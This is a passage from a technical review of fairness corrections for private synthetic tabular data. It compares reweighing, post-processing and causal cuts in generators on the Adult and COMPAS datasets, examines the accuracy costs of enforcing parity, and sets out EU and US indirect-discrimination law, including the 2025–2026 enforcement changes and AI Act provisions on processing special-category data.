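*Post-processing* changes the classifier's decisions without changing the classifier. *Reject option classification* approves applicants from the disadvantaged group whose scores are close to the cut-off and refuses those from the other group. *Equalised-odds post-processing* calculates how often to switch a yes or a no at random within each group so that the decisions satisfy equalised odds. A calibrated version is also meant to keep the scores usable as probabilities. All three methods require data on each applicant's group.

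Researchers disagree about which approach is best on real data. In the tests reported in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, constrained training matched or beat every other method, within statistical uncertainty. Across more than 11,000 models, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) finds that post-processing the most accurate model could achieve any of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates.

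None of these corrections works on a naive table if the user has only the random column Ŝ. The two groups defined by Ŝ have the same distribution of features and the same approval rate, so every weight is about 1, the constraint on the gap already holds, and there is no difference for a repair to remove.

### A benchmark on private synthetic data

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) compared eight corrections applied after a private generator had produced the table. Besides Adult and COMPAS, they used census records from Utah and an artificial dataset with a known bias. They generated tables with MST and with AIM, a newer method that also works from noisy counts but chooses them in several rounds. They covered twelve privacy levels and three kinds of classifier, with 20 repetitions each, and tested every classifier on real records.

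In 20,998 comparisons between AIM runs with a correction and otherwise identical runs without one, corrections reduced the difference in positive predictions between groups by 0.088 on average, and the difference in true positive rates by 0.119. But the difference in accuracy between the groups grew by 0.020.

Among the corrections made before training, reweighing reduced the gap in positive predictions fairly reliably but lowered accuracy somewhat. *Learned fair representations*, which recodes the features to hide S, made the gap very small but the predictions much worse, and on COMPAS the recoded data sometimes lost one of the two outcomes. The *disparate impact remover*, a software version of Feldman and colleagues' repair, had almost no effect. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suspect that their data did not meet its assumptions. They had numbered unordered categories such as occupation, and ranks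 based on arbitrary numbers mean little.

Exponentiated gradient gave modest improvements and kept most of the accuracy, while grid search had hardly any effect. Tuning the settings did not change this. Reject option classification and equalised-odds post-processing gave the best balance of predictive quality and fairness. On a score combining the two, the better of these methods beat the best correction made before training in 73% of comparisons and the best correction made during training in 79%.

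Angelozzi and Arcolezi attribute this to post-processing acting on predictions, while the other methods have to learn from noisy data. Post-processing also had two advantages that some other methods lacked. It used real labelled records to set its adjustments, and it used each person's group when making decisions. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers set the adjustments with private synthetic records instead. But the method still needs each person's group, so the result is of little help to a lender who does not know applicants' groups or is not allowed to use them.

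### Adding cuts in the generator

Golob and colleagues added the direct, selective and full cuts to this benchmark, using MST and XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. They repeated each run five times. The table shows the gap among real people at a privacy budget of ε = 10.

| Correction | Extra step for each applicant | Gap, Adult | Gap, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.073 | 0.190 |
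| Reweighing | none | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| Disparate impact remover | repair the features, using S | 0.105 | 0.205 |
| Learned fair representations | recode the features, in some versions using S | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Exponentiated gradient | none | 0.058 | 0.053 |
| Grid search | none | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| Reject option | adjust the decision, using S | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Equalised odds | adjust the decision, using S | 0.015 | 0.023 |
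| Calibrated equalised odds | adjust the decision, using S | 0.040 | 0.415 |
| Direct cut in generator | none | 0.062 | 0.155 |
| Selective cut in generator | none | 0.029 | 0.155 |
| Full cut in generator | none | 0.006 | 0.148 |

On Adult, the full cut left the smallest gap, 0.006 against 0.015 for equalised-odds post-processing. With the stricter privacy budget of ε = 1, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.010 for the cut and 0.009 for post-processing. On COMPAS, post-processing left a much smaller gap than the cut, 0.023 against 0.148. Golob and colleagues suggest that a generator's private structure sometimes contains few links to cut.

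These results are hard to interpret because every method scored within about a point of always guessing the majority class, which is right 76% of the time on Adult and 53% on COMPAS. Learned fair representations scored below that baseline. Golob and colleagues therefore left accuracy out of the comparison, but a small gap may only mean that the classifier learned little.

The equalised-odds result on Adult gives an idea of how little. When both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap in positive predictions equals

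(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in actual outcome rates)

The actual rates of high income differ by 0.195 between men and women. If the method equalised the error rates exactly, a gap of 0.015 between their predicted rates means that the classifier predicted a high income for high earners only about 8 percentage points more often than for low earners. Despite its near-parity, such a classifier would be of little use to a lender who needs to predict income.

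The choice of MST probably contributed to the classifiers' poor performance. Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that, whatever the correction, classifiers trained on MST's tables performed much worse than those trained on real data, even with a looser privacy budget. Repeating the comparison with AIM and reporting AUC would show whether the cuts remain competitive when the classifiers are useful.

### Who should make the correction?

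Golob and colleagues argue that a publisher should correct the generator because it does not know who will use a public table. Users can drop, alter or replace a correction to the classifier or its decisions, but the effects of a correction to the generator are already in the table they receive. Correcting the generator also works without asking applicants for their group.

They go too far in saying that only the generator offers this. A publisher can also resample a finished table, or correct a private one with a method such as SAFES, and release the result. Their argument is strongest against corrections that each user has to apply to its own classifier or applicants.

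The main objection is that fairness depends on how the data will be used and on which population, and the publisher may not know either. A correction that suits one context may not suit another, which Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, call the "portability trap", a term from earlier work. Suppose a publisher in a segregated city removes the link between postcode and loan. A lender using the table in a city where the groups live side by side loses a harmless predictor. In a third city, where credit union membership identifies the group, removing the postcode link does not protect applicants if the table still links membership to the loan.

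Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, give similar examples for purchased models. A hospital might buy a model that has equal true positive rates for men and women in the training data but not among its own patients. They keep the model and change the disadvantaged group's features in the population where the hospital uses it. Giving that group the other group's distribution of features can increase the disparity. In one of their invented examples, doing so raised the difference in false positive rates from 25.1% to 43.6%, while a different distribution eliminated the difference.

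The hospital needs a sample of its own patients, with their features, outcomes and groups, to find the right distribution, and a distant publisher would not have one. Patients must also reveal their group when the hospital applies the model to them. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where it is legal and ethical to treat groups differently, as it often is in medicine.

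## What does breaking the dependence cost in fidelity and accuracy?

A publisher that breaks the link between S and the outcome also discards information that helps predict the outcome. The usual fidelity scores hardly change, but classifiers trained on the table can become much less accurate. Whether that loss matters depends partly on whether the recorded outcomes were fair.

### A limit for every classifier

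A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the positive outcome. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

The proof is short. Write p₁ and p₀ for the base rates, q₁ and q₀ for the rates at which the classifier predicts the positive outcome, and e₁ and e₀ for the error rates. A correct prediction adds nothing to the difference between the number of predicted positives and the number of actual ones, and a wrong prediction changes it by one. So |p₁ − q₁| ≤ e₁, and likewise |q₀ − p₀| ≤ e₀. Going from p₁ to p₀ by way of q₁ and q₀ gives

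|p₁ − p₀| ≤ |p₁ − q₁| + |q₁ − q₀| + |q₀ − p₀| ≤ e₁ + |q₁ − q₀| + e₀

and therefore

e₁ + e₀ ≥ |p₁ − p₀| − |q₁ − q₀|

The last term, the classifier's gap, is zero under demographic parity, so at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates.

In the version of Adult that Zhao and Gordon used, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, so the limit is 0.197. A neural network trained with no fairness constraint misclassified 19.5% of men and 8.0% of women. Those rates sum to 0.275, which is above the limit. The limit would matter only for a classifier far more accurate than any researchers have trained on these columns.

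Zhao and Gordon also trained the network against an adversary that tried to predict sex from the network's internal values. The table shows the results for several weights on the adversary. For comparison, the last row shows the results of predicting a low income for everyone. The error rates for men and women are calculated from the sums and differences that Zhao and Gordon report.

| Weight on the adversary | Gap | Errors, everyone | Errors, men | Errors, women |
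|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 15.7% | 19.5% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 0.113 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 16.6% | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.028 | 20.1% | 23.6% | 12.4% |
| Low income for everyone | 0 | 24.6% | 31.0% | 11.3% |

Reducing the gap from 0.189 to 0.032 added less than one percentage point of error. The increase was small because changing a prediction adds few errors when the classifier was unsure. For someone with a score of 0.45, switching the prediction from low to high income makes it wrong 55% of the time instead of 45%, which adds only 0.10 errors on average. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and barely changed the gap. At a weight of 50, the network was wrong about women more often than a rule that assumes every woman has a low income.

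Parity can increase error even when the limit doesn't bind. At the bank whose staff approve 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, the limit on the sum of the two groups' error rates is 0.40. A classifier that knows the group and approves only group 1 misclassifies 30% of each group, so its sum is 0.60, already above the limit. Any rule that uses the group and the postcode and approves equal shares of the two groups misclassifies half of all applicants. Parity therefore raises the overall error rate from 30% to 50%.

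The limit on accuracy applies to demographic parity. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) show in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that it disappears under equalised odds, which a perfect classifier satisfies because it makes no errors in either group. But a perfect classifier's approval rates still differ between groups by the difference in base rates, so switching to equalised odds would not give a publisher equal approval rates.

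### What the cuts cost

Golob and colleagues measured how much cutting paths in a generator reduces accuracy. They trained random forests on the synthetic tables and tested them on real people's records. Averaged over their runs, the selective cut lowered the AUC by about 0.08 and the full cut by about 0.16. The drops differed widely between generators, as the AUC figures in this table show. The table covers the same runs as the earlier table of gaps for the four families.

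| Family and dataset | No cut | Direct cut | Selective cut | Full cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, Adult | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.737 | 0.640 |
| GANs, Adult | 0.770 | 0.762 | 0.612 | 0.535 |
| Diffusion, Adult | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.622 | 0.493 |
| TabPFN, Adult | 0.846 | 0.842 | 0.655 | 0.489 |
| Counts, COMPAS | 0.662 | 0.666 | 0.644 | 0.626 |
| GANs, COMPAS | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.620 | 0.554 |
| Diffusion, COMPAS | 0.647 | 0.633 | 0.601 | 0.515 |
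| TabPFN, COMPAS | 0.693 | 0.676 | 0.633 | 0.536 |

The direct cut barely reduced fidelity or accuracy. On Adult, the full cut removed an average of 8.75 links per run, enough to make income in the table close to a random draw, and classifiers trained on the diffusion and TabPFN tables did no better than chance. The losses on COMPAS were smaller, partly because even classifiers trained on real data reach an AUC of only 0.697.

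The generator that gives the most accurate classifiers before a cut may not do so afterwards. TabPFN leads on Adult with no cut, but after the selective cut its AUC is 0.655, against 0.737 for the count-based generators. The count-based generators also lose less accuracy for each unit of gap removed. The selective cut narrowed their gap by 0.086 and lowered their AUC by 0.057, while it narrowed TabPFN's gap by 0.119 and lowered its AUC by 0.191. The remaining gap is larger for the count-based generators, at 0.125 against 0.081 for TabPFN.

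Van Breugel and colleagues had found a much smaller loss in predictive performance from a selective cut on Adult when they introduced DECAF in 2021. Their AUC was 0.781 with no cut, 0.765 with the direct cut, 0.769 with the selective cut and 0.672 with the full cut. They protected only sex and accepted occupation among other features, so their selective cut left most of the useful predictors in place. Golob and colleagues averaged over three lists, two of which also protect race and one of which has only two admissible features. The loss from a selective cut therefore depends heavily on which features the publisher calls admissible.

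Classifiers can get close to parity on Adult with a smaller loss of accuracy than the newer generators suggest. The network that Zhao and Gordon trained against an adversary had a parity gap of 0.032 and classified about 83% of people correctly. Classifiers trained on data from Abroshan and colleagues' generator, which penalises outcomes that sex helps to predict, had a gap of 0.022 and an AUC of 0.833. But those classifiers used sex to offset the other columns, and the adversarial network may have done the same. A generator that removes the dependence has to work for classifiers that cannot use sex in this way.

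Van Breugel and colleagues point out that a user who can choose among published tables and cares only about predicting the recorded outcomes will pick one of the most biased.

### Scrambled outcomes

A classifier that has learned nothing treats all groups alike, so some of the parity after a cut may come from lost accuracy. Golob and colleagues' scrambling test on 11 datasets, described earlier, estimates how much. For TabPFN, adding random noise to the outcomes closed 98% as much of the gap between groups as the full cut did and 82% as much as the selective cut did, slightly more than for diffusion.

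Noise narrows the gap because it pushes every score towards the average. If a program shuffles the outcomes of a share m of the rows, the score for features x becomes

(1 − m) r(x) + m P(Y = 1)

On Adult, where 24% of people have a high income, if half of the outcomes are shuffled, only people whose original score was above 0.76 still score above 0.5. If two-thirds are shuffled, nobody scores above 0.5, so the classifier predicts a low income for everyone and the gap disappears.

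A publisher could corrupt the outcome column, without a causal graph or any record of S, and get almost all of the parity that Golob and colleagues measured after the full cut. The selective cut does somewhat better, since about a fifth of its effect with TabPFN, and a quarter with diffusion, comes from removing the right links.

The cut still has an advantage over shuffling when decisions depend on rank. Shuffling compresses the scores but, apart from random error, leaves people in the same order. A lender that approves the top fifth of applicants, instead of everyone who scores above 0.5, would therefore still favour the group with the better proxy values. If the full cut works as intended, the scores no longer depend on any feature that S influences, so proxies give no group an advantage at any threshold. Golob and colleagues compared yes-or-no predictions, so their comparison could not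 show this benefit.

### Why fidelity scores hardly change

Golob and colleagues measured fidelity as the average total variation distance over pairs of columns. The selective cut changed this score by 0.001 and the full cut changed it by 0.003, both far smaller than the differences between generators.

The average moves so little because a cut affects only a few pairs. Adult has 15 columns, including income, so it has 105 pairs, and 14 of them include income. If a generator copied everything perfectly except that it made income independent of sex, the distance for that pair would be 0.086, and the average over all pairs would rise by 0.0008. If nine of the income pairs moved as far, the average would rise by 0.007. But a classifier that predicts income depends on the relationships that the cut changed, so its AUC can fall sharply while the fidelity score barely moves. An average over only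 the 14 income pairs would be more useful, and would be 0.055 with nine altered pairs.

The same pattern appears in DECAF's results on Adult. Van Breugel and colleagues scored how realistic the synthetic rows were and how much of the real data's variety they covered. Realism was 0.780 with no cut and 0.781 with the full cut, and coverage fell only from 0.920 to 0.881, while the AUC fell by 0.109.

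A cut can even produce a more faithful table than randomising S. For the bank whose staff ignore postcodes, the naive table has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.355 bits from the real data. The divergence is only 0.119 bits if the publisher keeps the true group and postcode columns and makes only the loan independent of both. Unlike the naive table, this one doesn't pass on the discrimination, but it is useless for predicting who got a loan because its loans are unrelated to group or postcode.

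### Why some cuts cost more than others

The number of links that a cut removes differs between generators, so Golob and colleagues also calculated the effects per removed link. They compared count-based generators with GANs and diffusion models that follow a causal graph. Under the selective cut, each removed link narrowed the gap by about 0.03 in both kinds, but it lowered AUC by 0.033 in the generators with a causal graph and by 0.014 in the count-based ones.

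They attribute the difference to when the link is cut. A count-based generator leaves out the forbidden pair before it fits its model, while a generator with a causal graph receives random stand-ins only after it has learned all the links. Its income network may then have to predict the income of an 18-year-old with a doctorate, a combination absent from its training data. Errors in that prediction then spread to any columns that depend on income.

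Refitting may also help by letting the remaining columns pick up part of the effect that the cut removed, through the omitted-variable bias described earlier. At the bank where diplomas are admissible and postcodes are not, a count-based generator leads to scores of 0.67 for people with a diploma and 0.33 for everyone else, compared with 0.65 and 0.35 with random stand-ins. The stronger link with the diploma is easier for a classifier to learn.

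Golob and colleagues did not separate these explanations. They could do so by training a generator whose causal graph omits the forbidden parents from the start. If extrapolation is the main cause, most of the extra degradation should disappear.

### Accuracy against biased records

All of these losses are drops in agreement with recorded outcomes. If a bank's staff discriminated, a classifier that agrees less often with the bank's records may be making better decisions.

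Suppose fair staff at the bank that ignores postcodes would have approved 70% of each group, but the actual staff wrongly refused many members of group 0. A classifier that approves all of group 1 and none of group 0 matches the bank's records for 70% of applicants and the fair decisions for 50%. Approving everyone matches the records for 50% and the fair decisions for 70%. The Zhao–Gordon limit is 0.40 against the records but zero against the fair decisions, because the fair base rates are equal.

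In their credit experiment with DECAF, van Breugel and colleagues scored classifiers against the approvals as they stood before bias was injected. The AUC rose from 0.713 with no cut to 0.877 with the direct cut and 0.875 with the full cut. Fidelity to the original records also improved, with coverage rising from 0.601 to 0.922 under the full cut. Breaking the dependence improved every measure except realism, which fell slightly.

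This was a favourable case because there was only one indirect link to cut, so the full cut discarded almost nothing useful. The original approvals were also a lender's decisions, which may have involved some discrimination.

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a real dataset of 856 school students that contains both people's guesses about how well each student would do and the students' actual results. They trained classifiers on the guesses, using ten fairness methods at various strengths. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when judged against the guesses but more accurate when judged against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The sample is small and the actual results probably contain some bias too, but the bias in the guesses wasn't simulated.

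In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan criticise researchers for acknowledging biased outcomes when they design fair models but ignoring them when they evaluate those models. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) support this view in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* by proving that there are always ideal distributions on which the best classifier is both fair and accurate, even if the same classifier shows a trade-off on the biased data. But the proof is not evidence that such a distribution describes the world, so a publisher still needs a reason to think that the difference in recorded outcomes is a mistake.

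Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when training with a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier. They assume that this classifier approves the same share of both groups and is wrong equally often in each. A biased process turns some of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes into negative ones, or loses some of that group's records. If the bias is strong enough, the classifier with the fewest errors on the biased data rejects everyone in the disadvantaged group.

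Requiring equal true positive rates prevents this, because the classifier would have to refuse everyone in the other group as well, which would cause many errors. The best classifier still meets the requirement on the biased data, because the bias removes positive outcomes at random and the classifier approves the same share of those that are left. Blum and Stangl prove that the requirement recovers the best classifier, however strong the bias, if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong for fewer than a quarter of people.

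They conclude that demographic parity, which the full cut aims for, does not have this property. In their counterexample, half of the disadvantaged group's positive records are missing, so the best classifier approves a third of that group's remaining records and half of the other group's, and the constraint rules it out. If outcomes are altered instead, everyone's features stay the same, so the best classifier still approves equal shares and the constraint allows it. *How to be fair?* (2024) likewise finds that a classifier's gap in approval rates is the same on biased and unbiased data when only the outcomes are biased, but not when the bias affects whose records exist. A bank's data has biased outcomes if the bank wrongly refused applicants, and missing records if it discouraged people from applying.

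Fairness measures that use the recorded outcomes can mislead even when only the outcomes are biased. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives an example from programs that mark out regions of a picture. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the researchers raised the level of corruption in the training labels from 50% to 75%. The performance gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the correct ones.

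None of this excuses the losses on Adult. A woman's income in 1994 may reflect unfair pay, but it was still her income, and a lender who wants to know whether she could repay a loan needs to predict it. Loan approvals are different because they record staff decisions rather than applicants' ability to repay. A publisher can dismiss a loss of AUC only if the outcome column is a doubtful record of what users want to predict.

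### Which groups bear the loss

An average loss can hide a larger loss for one group. In Zhao and Gordon's results, raising the adversary's weight from zero to 5 increased men's error rate by 0.6 percentage points and women's by 1.5. Golob and colleagues report AUC only for everyone together, so their results do not show whether the cuts harm one group's predictions more than another's.

Even a generator that doesn't break the dependence copies some groups less accurately than others. Andrey and colleagues tested two of the causes described earlier, a small group and relationships too complicated for the generator, on artificial tables with six yes-or-no columns and 40,000 rows. Each cause made the copy of the affected group less accurate, and their effects added up.

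They then used nearly 490,000 US census records from five states, in which white people outnumber Black people by about ten to one. The table shows their results, in hundredths, for two private generators at ε = 10. *Distance* is the average mismatch over pairs of columns, and *AUC lost* is how much worse a classifier predicts income for a group when trained on synthetic instead of real data.

| Generator | Measure | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
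|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one model | distance | 1.95 | 2.12 | 8.22 | 8.10 |
| AIM, one model | AUC lost | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| AIM, a model per group | distance | 1.41 | 1.40 | 4.44 | 4.59 |
| AIM, a model per group | AUC lost | 0.62 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 0.75 |
| MST, one model | distance | 7.57 | 6.96 | 16.05 | 16.34 |
| MST, one model | AUC lost | 7.89 | 10.37 | 8.05 | 9.97 |
| MST, a model per group | distance | 4.84 | 5.10 | 7.80 | 7.13 |
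| MST, a model per group | AUC lost | 7.30 | 12.65 | 15.91 | 11.58 |

With a single model, the mismatch between synthetic and real records was at least twice as large for Black people as for white people, whichever generator was used. AUC loss followed a different pattern. With MST, it was larger for women of both races than for men, although the mismatch was about the same for both sexes. A publisher who checked only fidelity would have misjudged which groups lost the most AUC.

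Fitting a separate model to each group brought the synthetic records closer to the real ones for all four groups. It also reduced the loss of AUC for all four groups with AIM, but nearly doubled the loss for Black men with MST. Under the strictest privacy setting, separate models increased the loss of AUC for Black men and Black women with all three private generators tested, even though the synthetic records for these two groups mostly became closer to the real ones.

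Separate models also work against the aim of breaking the dependence. Andrey and colleagues assume that the real distribution is sound and want to copy it equally well for everyone, so they want the table to keep each group's own patterns, which include the proxies. They note that a generator built this way cannot select a structure in which the features are independent of S, although its estimates for the groups could still happen to agree. A publisher who uses separate models to copy a small group well will therefore need to do more to stop the data from passing on the effects of S.

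## When is relying on a proxy unlawful, and may the protected attribute be used to correct for it?

A lender that trains a classifier on a naive table can break the law even if no one on its staff has seen an ethnicity column. European and American courts compare a rule's effects on real people in different groups, and they allow the rule if its user can justify it. Since 2025, US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing this part of the law, although Congress has not repealed it.

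### The European test

The main European text on race is Directive 2000/43, which covers jobs, education, social protection and the supply of goods and services, including housing. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. A finding of indirect discrimination has three parts:

1. The provision, criterion or practice is apparently neutral.
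2. It would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others.
3. The defendant cannot justify it objectively by a legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means.

Other directives apply the same test to sex and, in employment, to religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The complainant must establish facts that suggest discrimination, and statistics may be enough to do so. The defendant must then prove that there was none.

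### Electricity meters in Dupnitsa

In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a company that treated customers differently according to where they lived. In 1999 and 2000 CHEZ, an electricity distributor, put the meters of every customer in one district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa on pylons six to seven metres above the ground. Most of the district's residents were Roma. Elsewhere the company hung its meters at 1.70 metres, usually on the customer's property. It said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, could not check her meter and believed the company was overcharging her.

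The Court held that the practice was direct discrimination if the residents' ethnic origin had determined CHEZ's decision, even though some residents were not Roma. The Bulgarian court could infer this from CHEZ's conduct. CHEZ had used the high pylons only in districts known to be mostly Roma, and it had said in other cases that Roma were the main culprits. It had also produced no evidence of tampering, saying it was common knowledge.

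If ethnicity had played no part in the decision, the practice could still be indirect discrimination, which requires no discriminatory motive. It is enough that the practice disadvantages a considerably greater proportion of one group, even if the disadvantage is not serious or obvious. The Court set no numerical threshold comparable to the four-fifths rule. A criterion counts as neutral only if it is different from the protected characteristic and not equivalent to it, so using a proxy that identified the group exactly might count as direct discrimination, which is much harder to defend. The value "wife" in Adult's family relationship column is an obvious candidate for such a proxy.

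The Court accepted that preventing fraud and protecting the electricity supply were legitimate aims. But CHEZ had to prove that the tampering had happened and how widespread it was, and explain why a major risk remained some 25 years later. It also had to show that nothing less restrictive would work. The anti-discrimination commission had noted that other distributors had returned to meters at normal height. Even if there was no alternative, the Bulgarian court would have to weigh the harm, including the stigma for a whole district when most residents had done nothing wrong. The Court indicated that the practice could not pass this test but left the final decision to the Bulgarian court. Before that court ruled, the company agreed to lower the meters, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity*.

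A classifier that uses postcode scores applicants partly on what their neighbours have done. A lender discriminates directly if it uses postcode because of the protected attributes of the people who live there. If the classifier instead learned to use postcode from its training data, a claim of indirect discrimination is more likely, and the lender has to justify the result.

### Griggs and the American test

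In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), Black employees at a power plant challenged a rule requiring a high school diploma or passing scores on intelligence tests for certain jobs. The company had not designed either requirement to measure the ability to learn a particular job. The Court cited census figures for North Carolina, where 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. It ruled unanimously for the employees and held that the employer's good intentions were no defence (Teaching American History, *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*).

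The Court moved part of the burden of proof back to employees in 1989, in *Wards Cove Packing Company v. Atonio*. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which, as EBSCO notes in its entry on *Griggs*, wrote the original ruling into law. The Act amended Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. A claim now has three steps:

1. The person suing identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.
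2. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

Brightmine's *Trump Seeks to End Title VII Disparate Impact Liability* places the burden of proof in the last step on the employer, but the statute places it on the person suing. The exception in the first step suits classifiers because an applicant can rarely tell which of fifty columns caused a refusal.

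Outside employment, the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*, but required proof that the defendant's policy had caused the disparity. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes that such claims have also been recognised under equal credit law, although the statute does not explicitly provide for them.

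### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, 2025). He told all agencies to give its enforcement low priority, told the Attorney General to start repealing the rules that apply it to recipients of federal money under Title VI of the 1964 Act, and ordered reviews of pending cases and existing court settlements.

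Several US agencies rescinded their disparate impact rules in 2026. The Transportation Department did so in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July and now treats a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department did the same in a final rule (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

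The changes also affected credit. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had joined the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and other agencies in ending disparate-impact enforcement. The CFPB has also rolled back its fair-lending rules, but the rollback may not last, since a civil rights group filed a second lawsuit over it in October, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

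A president cannot repeal a statute by order, and this order requires agencies to follow applicable law. Job applicants can therefore still sue under Title VII, and tenants and home buyers under the Fair Housing Act. However, the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue under the agencies' Title VI disparate-impact rules. Only the agencies could enforce those rules, so repealing them ends federal disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI.

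State law also still applies. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA (2026)). Illinois, which has gone further than most states on proxies, amended its Human Rights Act to forbid employers, from January 2026, to use AI that has a discriminatory effect or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. The executive order directs the Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law might override such state laws.

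### Why a table with no gap is no defence

Both tests depend on how a practice affects the people subject to it. A lender that produced a naive table in court would prove only that approval rates were equal among invented people. The table might help show that the lender did not intend to discriminate, which matters where the law prohibits only intentional discrimination.

The naive table can also weaken the lender's defence. To justify a disparity caused by postcode, the lender has to show that postcode predicts something the lender has good reason to care about. At the bank whose staff ignore postcodes, postcode predicts past approvals only because it predicts the group. The naive table does not show this, so a lender with only that table may wrongly cite postcode's apparent influence on past approvals as its justification.

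Claims would normally be brought against the lender, because it decides who gets a loan, and not against the publisher of the table. But only the publisher could have found the problem, because it had the real records.

### Justification and admissible features

Deciding whether a practice is justified is similar to choosing admissible features. But a court judges one practice after a complaint, with evidence from both sides, whereas a publisher must choose the features in advance for every use of the table.

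The diploma was admissible in the earlier bank example, and most of the published lists for the Adult dataset accept education. But in *Griggs* the Supreme Court rejected a diploma requirement because the company could not connect it to the jobs in question. The same column could therefore be defensible in a table for hiring accountants but not in one for hiring plant workers.

Courts also consider how far a measure goes, which a list of admissible features doesn't show. In *CHEZ*, the company could have a legitimate reason to consider location and still lose if its measure did too much harm. A lender might be able to justify giving postcode a small weight but not refusing everyone in one area.

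The methods in the earlier sections may also strengthen a discrimination claim. A classifier with a much smaller gap and nearly the same accuracy could serve as the less discriminatory alternative in the American test and as the less restrictive means in the European one. Zhao and Gordon's adversarial training produced such a classifier on the Adult dataset, but an applicant who sued would have to show that the method works on the defendant's own data.

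### Why it is hard to hold the true attribute

Testing for proxies and removing them both require the true values of the protected attribute S, but the law restricts who may collect or keep them. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long barred most lenders outside the mortgage market from asking about race. This is why lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses.

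The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing *special categories* of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A publisher could therefore correct a table like Adult for sex under the ordinary rules, but would need an exception to correct it for race. Estimating race from other data may not avoid the prohibition, since the Court of Justice held in 2022, in a case about officials' declarations of interests, that the prohibition also covers data from which someone could infer sexual orientation.

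Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act created an exception for correcting bias. It applied to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, deleted that paragraph and moved its contents to a new Article 4a. A provider may process special categories only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if it meets six conditions:

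1. It cannot do the job effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data".
2. It limits re-use and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
3. It controls and documents access to the data.
4. It does not pass the data to other parties or give them access.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
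6. It records why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The amendment also extends the exception to companies that deploy high-risk systems, and to the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The exception does not oblige them to look for bias. Article 4a is in a chapter that already applies, so providers can prepare for the high-risk requirements before those take effect.

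In January 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities asked for the exception to remain narrowly defined and limited to what is strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the political agreement on the amendment reinstated the strict-necessity standard.

### Can synthetic data do the job instead?

The first condition does not require a bank to use a naive synthetic table instead of real ethnicity data, because such a table cannot meet the need, however good the generator. As the postcode example showed, banks with very different gaps between real groups can have the same naive table, so no test run on it can show how large a given bank's gap is.

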